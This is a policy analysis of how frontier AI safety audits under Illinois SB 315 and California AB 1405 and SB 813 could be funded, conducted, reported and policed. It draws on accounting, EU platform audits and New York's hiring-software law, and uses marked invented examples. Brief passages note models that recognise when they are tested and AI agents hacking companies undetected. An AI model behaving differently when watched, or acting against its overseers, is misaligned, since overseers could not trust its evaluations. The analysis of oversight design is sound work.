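Illinois could try something like the Gujarat system by amending SB 315, which already allows the state to charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, according to Latham & Watkins. Under the amended law, the state would collect audit fees in the same way and assign each developer a qualified auditor. The developer could object only if the auditor had a conflict of interest or posed a security risk.

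Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the system depend on one another. A state that copied only one might therefore be disappointed. If the state pays auditors from a fund but nobody checks their work, a developer can pay them extra on the side. If someone checks the work but developers still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business. And if the fee is too low to cover a proper audit, even an independent auditor will skip some of the work.

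Central assignment would be the hardest part to introduce. With only four or five qualified auditors, the state would have few to choose from at random, especially after excluding those that had recently worked for the developer. It would also have to set a fair price for work that hardly anyone has done before. Auditors would have less reason to compete by developing better methods, unless the state rewarded them for it. A levy on so few companies could also give them a lot of influence over how the state spent the money.

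A more realistic start would be to let developers keep choosing their auditors, but pool fees from developers to pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. American accounting has a similar arrangement. Public companies hire their own auditors but also pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect the auditors' work. If each developer's annual audit cost $1 million, repeating a fifth of the work at proportional cost would add $200,000 a year. The second team might rerun some tests on the same version of the model and compare a sample of the auditor's findings with the developer's records. Developers could still drop strict auditors, but lenient ones would be more likely to get caught.

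Funding audits from general taxation would end auditors' financial dependence on developers. But taxpayers would then cover the compliance costs of some very rich companies, and a government could cut the budget after an embarrassing report. Anthropic has suggested that governments help to fund evaluators. That funding seems better suited to training staff and developing methods than to paying for every audit permanently.

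Donations have similar limits. They let METR refuse developers' money, but METR has to keep raising enough to compete with the salaries developers offer. Many of its donors presumably worry about the dangers of AI, and a developer might complain that this makes METR too harsh. More importantly, donors can't give an evaluator access to a developer's records. METR had no legal right to see OpenAI's transcripts, so it had to accept OpenAI's terms or go without them. An Illinois auditor will have a right to the records it needs, but only after a developer hires it.

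California can't easily copy the Gujarat system, because the state doesn't require any developer to have an audit and so has no audits to assign. The registry's fees couldn't pay for audits either. But the agency could set a professional standard requiring auditors to disclose how much of their income comes from each client, and it could do this before the registry opens.

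## Carrying out the audit and reporting it

An Illinois audit begins when a developer hires an auditor and ends when the developer publishes a redacted report on its website. In between, the auditor has to turn the developer's promises into questions it can answer from records, obtain those records, and decide how serious any failure is. SB 315 has fairly detailed rules on access and reporting but leaves most of the rest to the auditor's judgement.

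### Scope and access

The contract should specify whether the audit covers only the Act's framework requirements, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it, or also incident reports and whistleblower protection. The broader audit costs more, but it protects the developer if a court later decides that the Act requires it.

The developer must then give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. For example, if a public framework redacts the test score at which a model counts as dangerous, an outside reader would not know that the developer had raised that score a week before a release. The auditor can see both versions and check whether the developer published the change with a justification, as the Act requires for material modifications.

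A developer and its auditor may disagree about what is "reasonably necessary." The developer might hand over its safety committee's minutes but say that the auditor doesn't need the engineers' messages, even though someone is most likely to admit skipping a test in those messages. An auditor that loses this argument still has some leverage, because its report must describe the nature of the information it reviewed, and it can list there what it requested but didn't receive.

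The contract should also cover the developer's security rules, such as a confidentiality agreement and limits on notes and copies. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start writing these rules into their contracts well before 2028. Auditors should negotiate at the same time for the right to keep working papers, which record what they examined and why they reached each conclusion, even if the papers must stay in a locked room at the developer's office.

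An auditor that can't take copies could keep a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. If anyone later changes a single character of the file, the hash no longer matches. But a hash can't restore a file the developer has deleted, so the contract would also have to require the developer to keep the originals. Even that might not satisfy California's AB 1405, which requires the auditor itself to keep the evidence.

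### Gathering evidence

Frameworks are written in ordinary prose, and an auditor can't check a sentence like "we thoroughly test models before major releases" until it knows what "thoroughly" and "major" mean. The auditor and the developer should agree on these definitions before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise the developer can wait for the results and choose definitions that let it pass.

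Interviews are a good way to find out who was supposed to do what. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers tools for this, including a matrix of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, questions for each of those people about whether they did their part, and a rubric that rates both the process and the quality of the outcome. Interviews alone are weak evidence, though, because people forget things and have jobs to protect. A log that the testing software created automatically at the time is much stronger evidence.

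Records from different parts of the company should also agree with one another. Every quarter, Illinois developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An auditor can compare those summaries with the assessments and with what staff say happened.

The auditor also needs a complete list of the things to check, and shouldn't get it from the team being audited. If the safety team supplies the list of releases, a release that bypassed the safety team may not be on it. The engineers who run the servers, or the billing department, will have a more complete list.

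Sampling saves time but can miss a lot. If 20 of a company's 200 releases went out untested, an auditor who checked 10 at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing none of the 20. Checking 27 would bring that chance below 5 percent. A developer of frontier models will usually have few enough major releases for the auditor to check them all.

### A hypothetical finding: nine tests for ten releases

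*The companies and records in this example are invented.* In 2028, Northway promises in its framework that staff will test before each release whether the model can write working attack code. Northway hires Pruitt Dale, an accounting firm that has contracted two frontier-safety specialists.

Pruitt Dale gets a list of ten releases from the server engineers and looks for a test log for each. Nine logs name the version that Northway released and are dated before its release. The seventh release, a new coding model, went out on 14 July, but its log is dated 26 July. The safety lead explains that the testing computers had failed and the sales team had already announced the launch. Internal messages show that a manager used an emergency override to release the model anyway. The late test found nothing alarming.

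The framework makes no exception for broken computers, so the missed test is a deviation. Pruitt Dale next has to decide whether it is material. In accounting, an error is material if it could reasonably influence someone who relies on the accounts. By analogy, the missed test is material if it could change what a customer or the Attorney General thinks of Northway's safety procedures. The Act sets no percentage for this, and the circumstances matter more than the rate of one in ten.

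| Question | Less serious | More serious | Northway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company release? | A small fix to a tested model | A new or more capable model | A new model |
| Why did it miss the test? | Someone made a clerical mistake | Someone put the launch date first | Launch date |
| Could it happen again? | The release software now blocks untested models | The override still works | The override still works |
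| What did the late test find? | Nothing alarming | A dangerous ability | Nothing alarming |
| What did the company tell the public? | It disclosed the missed test | It claimed to have tested every model | It said nothing |

The harmless result should count for little, because nobody at Northway knew the result when the model went on sale. Pruitt Dale decides that the deviation is material.

Pruitt Dale separately judges that Northway "substantially complied", since Northway tested the other nine models on time and kept its other promises. A stricter auditor could reasonably disagree, arguing that a promise to test before release exists to stop a manager from putting a launch date ahead of testing. If Northway had missed three tests, Pruitt Dale's conclusion would be hard to defend.

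The wording of the finding might be:

> Northway's framework requires a test of the model's ability to write attack code before each release. We examined all ten releases in 2028. For nine of them, Northway tested the released version beforehand. A manager used an emergency override to release the seventh model on 14 July, and Northway tested it on 26 July. The result was within Northway's limit. We consider this a material deviation because the model was new and the override remains available. We recommend that any override require written approval from the head of safety. We did not assess whether the test reliably measures the ability.

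This gives readers enough to reach their own view. "Northway complied in 90 percent of cases" would be accurate but would omit the override, the part Northway needs to fix.

Lawyers' summaries of the Act differ on whether this finding has to appear. Latham & Watkins and Cooley list material deviations as a separate part of the report. Levi and colleagues say the auditor must explain deviations if the developer has *not* substantially complied. On that reading, Pruitt Dale could leave out the July release. The first reading seems better, since the public would learn very little from a report that omits deviations. An auditor may include them under either reading.

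### What the report must contain

Latham & Watkins lists seven required parts for the Illinois report. California's AB 1405, whose text CalMatters reproduces, has its own list for covered AI audits.

| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nearest requirement in AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied | The results, with the documentation needed to show their basis, and whether the auditee implemented and adhered to the internal safety protocols in scope |
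| Any material deviations, the reasons for each, and recommendations | For each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed and empowered senior people to run them | No separate item |
| The people who worked on the audit | No separate item |
| How the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have | No separate item |
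| The method and the nature of the information reviewed | The scope and objectives |
| The lead auditor's signature certifying the results | A signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements |
| No separate item | The audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access |

For the Illinois part on internal controls, Latham & Watkins expect auditors to examine whether the people in charge of safety have the authority and resources to do the job. They suggest that developers appoint a chief AI safety officer, involve the board and write down how staff should escalate incidents. Northway has a head of safety, but a manager could release a model without asking that person. Pruitt Dale should therefore discuss the July release in this part as well as under deviations.

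California's AB 1405 covers smaller failures better because it refers to each deficiency, material or not. Pruitt Dale would have to deal with the missed test even if the seventh release had been a trivial update.

California's statement of limitations is also an improvement on the Illinois list. An Illinois auditor can describe gaps in its evidence under "method", but one that wants to please its client can be vague about them. However, California's AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give its report to the auditee, while Illinois requires publication. A developer subject to both laws could commission and publish one report that satisfies both, and customers should ask for this.

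### Publication and retention

Within 30 days of receiving the Illinois report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send redacted copies to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. If Pruitt Dale delivers its report on 1 February 2029, Northway has until 3 March.

The developer is responsible for the summary, which is the only part that most people will read. Northway's summary could say that an independent auditor had confirmed its substantial compliance and omit the July override, leaving it only on page 40 of the full report. The contract could prevent this by requiring the auditor to write or approve the summary. Northway could black out technical details of the override for security reasons, but it would have trouble justifying redacting the fact that a manager used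 it.

State officials will start with the same redacted report as everyone else. They can ask for more if they suspect a violation, but a redaction may remove the detail that would have made them suspicious. Journalists may not learn more by asking the state because, according to LegiScan, the Act also exempts some information from Illinois's Freedom of Information Act.

The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. If Northway withdrew its last frontier model in 2031, it would have to keep the 2029 report until 2036. Under AB 1405, the auditor must instead keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, so until at least 2039 in this example. California's rule is more useful in a later dispute because it preserves the evidence and leaves the copy with someone other than the company under suspicion.

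### What a clean report can't establish

Even a perfect Illinois report would show only that the developer kept its promises, and those promises could be careless. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend letting companies design their own risk management as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. They add that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

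A company can also run every test it promised and still misjudge a model's risks because the tests measure the wrong thing. For example, a virology quiz measures what a model knows, but not whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help, which depends on laboratory skills. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several large developers, says outside evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests effectively measure the relevant abilities and risks. This is a sensible job for an outsider, but Illinois doesn't require auditors to do it.

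Recent system cards (the reports developers publish about new models) also describe models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

Audit findings may also be out of date by the time they are published. Northway's report will reach the public in March 2029, 14 months after the start of the year it covers. If Northway has replaced its models by then, a customer choosing the newest one will learn something about the company's habits from the report but nothing about that model. The findings about habits will still have some value, because a company that let a manager override a test last year may well do it again.

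An audit against a fixed criterion is still useful for what it covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) argues that assessing a system against a defined standard can be very effective at producing specific action, such as a required repair or a decision to keep a product off the market. It sees broader investigation as a way to learn when the established approach is not enough. Pruitt Dale can get the override fixed, but someone else will have to find the risks that nobody at Northway thought to include in the framework.

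### Europe's audits of online platforms

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Europe has already encountered some of these pitfalls with the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms and search engines. The platforms published the first reports in late November 2024.

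The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first round, auditors found that platforms met most of their individual obligations, but many platforms still received a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion therefore didn't distinguish a platform with one small failing from one with a dozen serious ones. "Substantially complied" has the opposite weakness, because it can describe a good record or a mediocre one.

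Auditors did best with obligations that were straightforward to check, such as the requirement that a platform's public archive of advertisements contain certain information. They had much more trouble with the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's wellbeing. The law names the risks but doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be or how far a platform must reduce a risk. Auditors often had to use the platform's own benchmarks and definitions. Some gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers got no independent view on several of the most disputed questions.

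Auditors also had trouble getting evidence, because the first audit period began as soon as the obligations did, when platforms were still building some of the systems that would record their compliance. Auditors relied heavily on documents, interviews and demonstrations from the platforms, and their reports don't always make clear whether they tested an algorithm or relied on an engineer's explanation of it. Illinois is likely to have the same problem in 2028, because its framework and audit duties start on the same day.

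Two of the European rules would improve the Illinois audit. European auditors must state the criteria and the materiality threshold they used for each obligation. If Pruitt Dale had written down in January that releasing any new model untested would be material, Northway couldn't have persuaded it to judge such a release less severely a year later. When a report isn't fully positive, European platforms must also say within a month how they will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justify not doing so, and they later publish this response with the audit. Illinois requires the auditor to recommend improvements but doesn't require the developer to respond.

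### Auditing the right thing

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on software used in hiring decisions, which CDT says appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

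The New York law requires a yearly bias audit that compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. But the city's rules cover software only if it largely replaces or outweighs human judgement. Each employer decides whether its software does, so an employer could avoid the audit by saying that a manager made the final choice. Researchers at Cornell University and other organisations had students check 391 employers, and the students found published audits from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had decided it didn't apply to them.

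Illinois avoids that loophole because computing power and revenue are much easier to establish than a program's role in a hiring decision. It does less well on CDT's other points. The audit concerns catastrophic risk, so it won't pick up harms that people already experience, such as a chatbot harming teenagers or a model screening out disabled applicants. It will examine the most important routes to a catastrophe only if the developer's framework mentions them. A developer will be able to quote "substantially complied" in its advertising or in court, but members of the public can't make the auditor look at a neglected problem.

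A useful assessment would therefore need a scope the developer can't narrow, a criterion that somebody other than the developer has examined, and enough evidence for the auditor to disagree with its client. The Illinois rules on access provide much of that evidence. To meet the requirements for scope and criterion, a state would have to add an outside judgement of the framework itself, which SB 315 leaves out.

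### Verifiers inside the laboratory

An auditor who visits once a year has to reconstruct what happened. Governor Newsom has raised the possibility of keeping verifiers in the laboratories all the time. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, he issued an executive order that asked the Government Operations Agency for advice on several changes to the law. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four:

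- requiring frontier companies to embed a designated IVO onsite to carry out regular audits and evaluations
- having the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that an IVO considers adequate
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check on an ongoing basis
- adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to the incidents that companies must report

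The order asked whether these changes would be feasible and effective. It did not impose any of them. (The governor's announcement also mentions requiring third parties to *write* companies' safety plans, which the order's own text does not. An IVO that wrote a plan would be a poor choice to verify it.)

The main reason to embed verifiers is that they can find problems sooner. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), AI agents had been hacking other companies, sometimes undetected for months. An annual auditor might arrive long after such an attack, when the developer has already deleted some of the logs. At Northway, an embedded verifier could have learned about the override on 14 July and asked for the test that day. It would also see models that the company uses internally and never releases, which a release-by-release audit can miss.

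The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar. It stations resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and moves them on after a few years so that they don't become too close to the staff. But those inspectors are government employees backed by a powerful regulator. An IVO is a private organisation, and if it had people at a developer's office every day, it could come to depend on that developer for much of its income, which rotating the staff would not prevent.

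Working on site doesn't guarantee that a verifier learns anything, either. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A verifier who works in a company's office but has no right to read the engineers' messages might learn less than an Illinois auditor who visits for six weeks with a legal right to the records.

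A law on embedded verifiers would have to specify what they may see, whom they may tell and what happens after they report a problem. If an embedded verifier at Northway had objected to the July release, the manager could have released the model anyway. The verifier would need at least a way to report directly to the state, and perhaps the power to delay a release for a few days while officials decide what to do. Embedding works best alongside a yearly report, because the public can't hear what a verifier says in a private meeting.

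The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield, who helped to devise regulatory markets, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. State standards would address the largest gap in the Illinois audit, because the developer would no longer choose its own criterion. The governor's summary does not specify whether the verifiers would work onsite.

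These proposals are not law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A California bill called the Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

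The September order directs the agency to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and to open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months before the deadline in AB 1405. These dates don't depend on new legislation, but a later governor could withdraw the order, and the ban on unregistered audits still begins on 1 January 2029. If the agency meets the new dates, auditors will have more than a year to register before the ban, and developers will have a public list to consult when they hire their first Illinois auditors in 2028.

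## Finding and disciplining bad auditors

A bad audit is hard to spot from outside. In California, the audited company may be the only reader of the report, and it has no reason to complain if it gets a better report than it deserves. Illinois reports will be public, but readers can't tell whether the auditor opened the files it describes. The auditor's staff are the most likely to know about a bad audit, and California's procedure depends largely on one of them reporting it.

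### A complaint under AB 1405

*The events in this example are invented.* In 2030 Ashby Evaluations reports that Northway tested all 12 of that year's models before release. A junior auditor at Ashby knows that her team opened only three of the 12 test logs and copied the other nine results from a spreadsheet Northway supplied.

The enacted text on CalMatters lets her report Ashby through the Government Operations Agency's website. Any "natural person" can do this, including a rival auditor or a customer. The agency must keep her report for as long as Ashby stays registered, plus ten years, and share it with other state agencies that need it for enforcement. Old reports are useful because a complaint that looks minor may look more serious when a second one arrives.

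Ashby may not stop her from filing the report or from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if her employment contract forbids it, and it may not retaliate against her. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that Ashby broke the law. But AB 1405 protects only the auditor's employees, so a freelance specialist working on the audit may have no protection under it. This is a problem because small audit teams often borrow experts.

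The agency "may" then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. Ashby has to keep the evidence for its results for ten years, so an investigator could ask for the nine logs and discover that Ashby never had them. But the agency doesn't have to investigate, finish by any deadline or tell the complainant what it found. Read literally, its power to investigate also depends on a complaint, so it couldn't act on a newspaper story until somebody filed one.

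Before removing Ashby from the registry, the agency must give it written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. A chance to cure makes sense for a mistake like leaving a registration number off a brochure. Ashby could open the nine logs and issue a corrected report, but Northway's customers might already have relied on the original. If a correction always prevented removal, a careless firm could skip the work and do it only when caught. The agency can set the rules for this stage, and it should accept a cure only for mistakes that misled nobody.

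Removal would stop Ashby from offering, selling or conducting covered audits, though it could still test models for developers. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to warn Ashby's clients. It also has no rule against the same people registering again under a new company name.

The agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 contains no fines, so the Attorney General would need to use a different law, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is very little compared with a $1 million audit fee, unless a court counts many violations. The state would probably have to use the same law against an auditor that never registered, because there would be no registration to remove.

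An earlier draft of the law explicitly banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, but the enacted law omits that ban. A knowingly false report would still violate the duty to use impartial judgment, but the explicit ban would have been easier to enforce.

### The separate route for accountants

If the accounting firm Pruitt Dale had copied the results instead, the agency would notify the firm and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The board would investigate under its existing procedures and report its findings and any resulting action to the agency.

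The board had warned legislators about overlapping oversight and extra costs, according to Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The separate route reduces the overlap, but the drafting is awkward. The agency notifies the board once the agency "determines" that an accountant has broken the law, yet the clause that lets the agency investigate excludes accountants. Read literally, the text requires the agency to reach a conclusion before anyone has investigated. In practice, the agency will probably have to pass credible complaints to the board and let the board establish the facts.

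Pruitt Dale has more to lose than Ashby. The board can fine it and suspend or revoke its permit, and losing the permit would also end its ordinary accounting work. Unlike Ashby, it must also have other accountants review the quality of its work every three years, because California requires this of firms that audit accounts. The reviewers might not choose an AI audit, or might not understand one, but they look at files without waiting for a complaint.

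### Suspending an independent verification organisation

SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. According to the enacted text on CalMatters, the procedures must take six matters into account:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
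- failure to maintain adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls into question its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The June 2026 bill had a similar list without cybersecurity, and the Assembly committee's staff say it applied to every registered auditor. The enacted list applies only to IVOs. Cybersecurity is a sensible addition, because a thief might find it easier to reach an unreleased model through an evaluator's laptop than through the developer's defences. But ordinary auditors can also hold sensitive documents, and AB 1405 has no cybersecurity rule for them.

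AB 1405 also does not provide for suspension, which would let the agency stop an IVO from taking new work during an investigation without prejudging the case.

The January version of SB 813 would also have let the commission end an IVO's designation if a model the IVO had verified caused the type of harm it was meant to check for, or if new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. The harm rule might have discouraged IVOs from assessing the most dangerous models, since a model can cause harm even after a careful evaluation. It would have worked better as a reason to open a review. Dropping the rule on obsolete methods is harder to justify, especially since the enacted law also drops the three-year limit on each designation. An IVO designated in 2028 could still be using the same tests in 2033, unless the agency decides that this violates appropriate standards.

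The agency's best chance to notice a problem with an IVO would be the IVO's yearly report. The report must summarise the IVO's methods and describe any changes to the information in its application, or to governance policies or funding that bear on its independence.

An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

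The report doesn't have to say how many assessments the IVO carried out or how many found serious problems. The January version would have required it to state the combined results, the fixes the IVO prescribed and whether companies made them. That information would help the Legislature spot an IVO that had assessed 40 models without criticising any.

### New York City's experience with complaints

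New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring-software law, requires employers to publish the yearly bias audit and to tell applicants that they use such software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, mainly by responding to complaints. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits but only 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the published audits reported that the software selected each group at at least 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have preferred to risk a $500 penalty than to publish evidence that could help a rejected applicant sue.

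The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in roughly the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, about three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

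Those 17 cases were not proven, and the employers may have had explanations. But a regulator can't conclude from two complaints in two years that companies are obeying the law. The comparison with California isn't exact, because the New York law punishes employers and not auditors. Still, a job applicant in New York can at least check a public website for a missing notice, while someone harmed by a bad covered audit in California may not know that the audit took place.

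### Inspections that don't wait for a complaint

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American financial auditors, actively looks for bad audits. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and every three years it inspects smaller firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the people who did the work.

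| Power | AB 1405 | SB 813 | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a complaint | Yes, but the agency can decline | Depends on the procedures the agency writes | Yes |
| Inspect audit files routinely | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat audits | No | No | Not normally; inspectors review the original evidence |
| Fine an auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Remove or suspend an auditor | Removal only | Both | Both |

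The inspectors' most serious finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct.

These deficiencies are common. The PCAOB found them in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, across all the firms it inspected. The combined rate for the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, was lower. It rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports a combined rate of 8 percent for 2025. Deloitte and EY were each at 5 percent, PwC at 9 percent and KPMG at 13 percent. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent.

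Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they reviewed in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The rates don't measure the quality of a typical audit, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents the audit profession, also warns that inspection findings aren't meant to be a comprehensive assessment of a firm. But the audit firms are experienced, have detailed standards and know that inspectors will come. New AI auditors without any of these advantages would be unlikely to make fewer mistakes.

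Inspecting frontier AI audits should be manageable because there will be few of them. If there were ten a year at $1 million each, repeating two would cost about $2 million. An inspector who only read the files would cost less, but would be less likely to notice a badly designed test.

California's agency could introduce some inspections without a new law. It could make inspections a condition of designation for IVOs, and might be able to require them of other auditors through the professional standards that AB 1405 lets it adopt. It would need legislation to impose fines. The federal discussion draft goes further than California. According to the Assembly committee's staff, a federal centre would receive and review the results of IVOs' audits, and could suspend or revoke their licences or otherwise discipline them.

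### Paying for oversight

According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, including an online enrolment and reporting system, staff, data management and complaint handling.

There seems to be no new estimate for the enacted law. Legislative analyses from late August 2026, reproduced by CalMatters, repeat the same range and still refer to an "Enrollment Fund", which the bill had already renamed the Registration Fund. The enacted version could well cost more because the agency has to handle investigations and contested removals.

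SB 813's final cost is even less certain, as the last Assembly analysis on CalMatters lists it as "Unknown". The earlier version with a standards commission would probably have cost tens of millions of dollars, so cost is a more plausible reason for dropping the commission than the Appropriations Committee's vote suggests.

If the Legislature paid nothing, auditors' registration fees would have to cover the website, the staff who process registrations, the complaint system, investigators and any legal disputes over removals.

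| Yearly cost of the scheme | Fee with 20 auditors | Fee with 200 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |

If there were 20 auditors, a firm that earned $2 million from two large audits would pay the state 12.5 to 25 percent of that income. Some firms would leave, which would raise the fee for the rest. Routine inspections would add to the cost.

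Fees from auditors also give the agency a reason to be lenient. With 20 registrants, each one provides 5 percent of the fee income, which the agency loses if it removes that auditor. The PCAOB mostly avoids this by charging public companies and brokerage firms instead of their auditors. California could charge auditees too, but most covered audits there will be voluntary, and a levy on each one would discourage companies from getting audited. Until more auditors register, funding investigations from general taxation seems better.

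### Auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means choosing an auditor for the answer it is likely to give. Northway might ask three firms how they would treat a missed safety test and hire the most lenient one. It might also replace a strict auditor after a bad report, and the rules on independence do little to prevent that.

A single change of auditor proves very little, because companies also change over price or service. Repeated changes after critical reports are more suspicious, as is an auditor that keeps attracting clients that others have criticised. An unusually low fee can also be a warning sign, since thorough work takes time. A long run of reports with no material deviations can be another, though some clients may just be careful.

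Customers in California will struggle to see these patterns, because the registry lists auditors but not their clients, and the law lets audit reports stay private. The agency could ask auditors to file the start and end dates of each engagement. In Illinois, anyone who compares the published reports from year to year will be able to see which developers have changed auditors.

Under American accounting rules, a public company that changes auditors must disclose whether it consulted the new one beforehand about how to treat particular transactions. Before accepting the job, the new auditor must ask the old one about disagreements with management. Both rules would suit AI audits, provided that confidentiality agreements let the old auditor answer.

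Developers could also shop for an IVO whose tests their models will pass, because each IVO can propose its own methods. A developer whose model resists simple hacking requests but fails against skilled attackers could choose an IVO that sends only simple requests. To discourage this, the agency could test every IVO each year on a model with planted weaknesses and publish the scores. A developer could still choose the IVO with the worst record, but the developer's customers would be able to see that record.

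### When the regulator is lenient

A regulator can also become too lenient with auditors, and the PCAOB's recent figures show how hard this is to detect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have brought the Big Four's deficiency rate down to 17 percent in 2025. The actual rate was less than half that. The article argues that if the firms had found a much better way to audit, the board should have been keen to explain it so that others could learn.

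Other signs suggest leniency. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The board survived an attempt to abolish it, but its budget later fell by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. The board imposed over 98 percent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties while Williams was chair.

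There are innocent explanations for some of this. A departing chair may hurry to finish cases, which would leave fewer for the next one. The Big Four's deficiency rate was already falling before the change of leadership, and inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they hadn't stopped looking. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the board's staff of improvement across a broad range of firms. But that report came from the organisation whose strictness is in question. The fall in the Big Four's rate probably reflects some real improvement, though it is impossible to tell how much.

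The comparison may get even harder because the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). If the method changes, a lower rate could reflect better audits or easier inspections. A regulator that changes its method should therefore apply both the old and new methods to the same sample of audits for at least a year.

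Auditors can also make a strict regulator's inspection results look better than they should. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine, with help from current and former board employees. KPMG staff then went back over those files. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. If an inspector of AI auditors reviewed every frontier audit, auditors would know that each one would be inspected, but the inspector could still keep secret which parts it would repeat.

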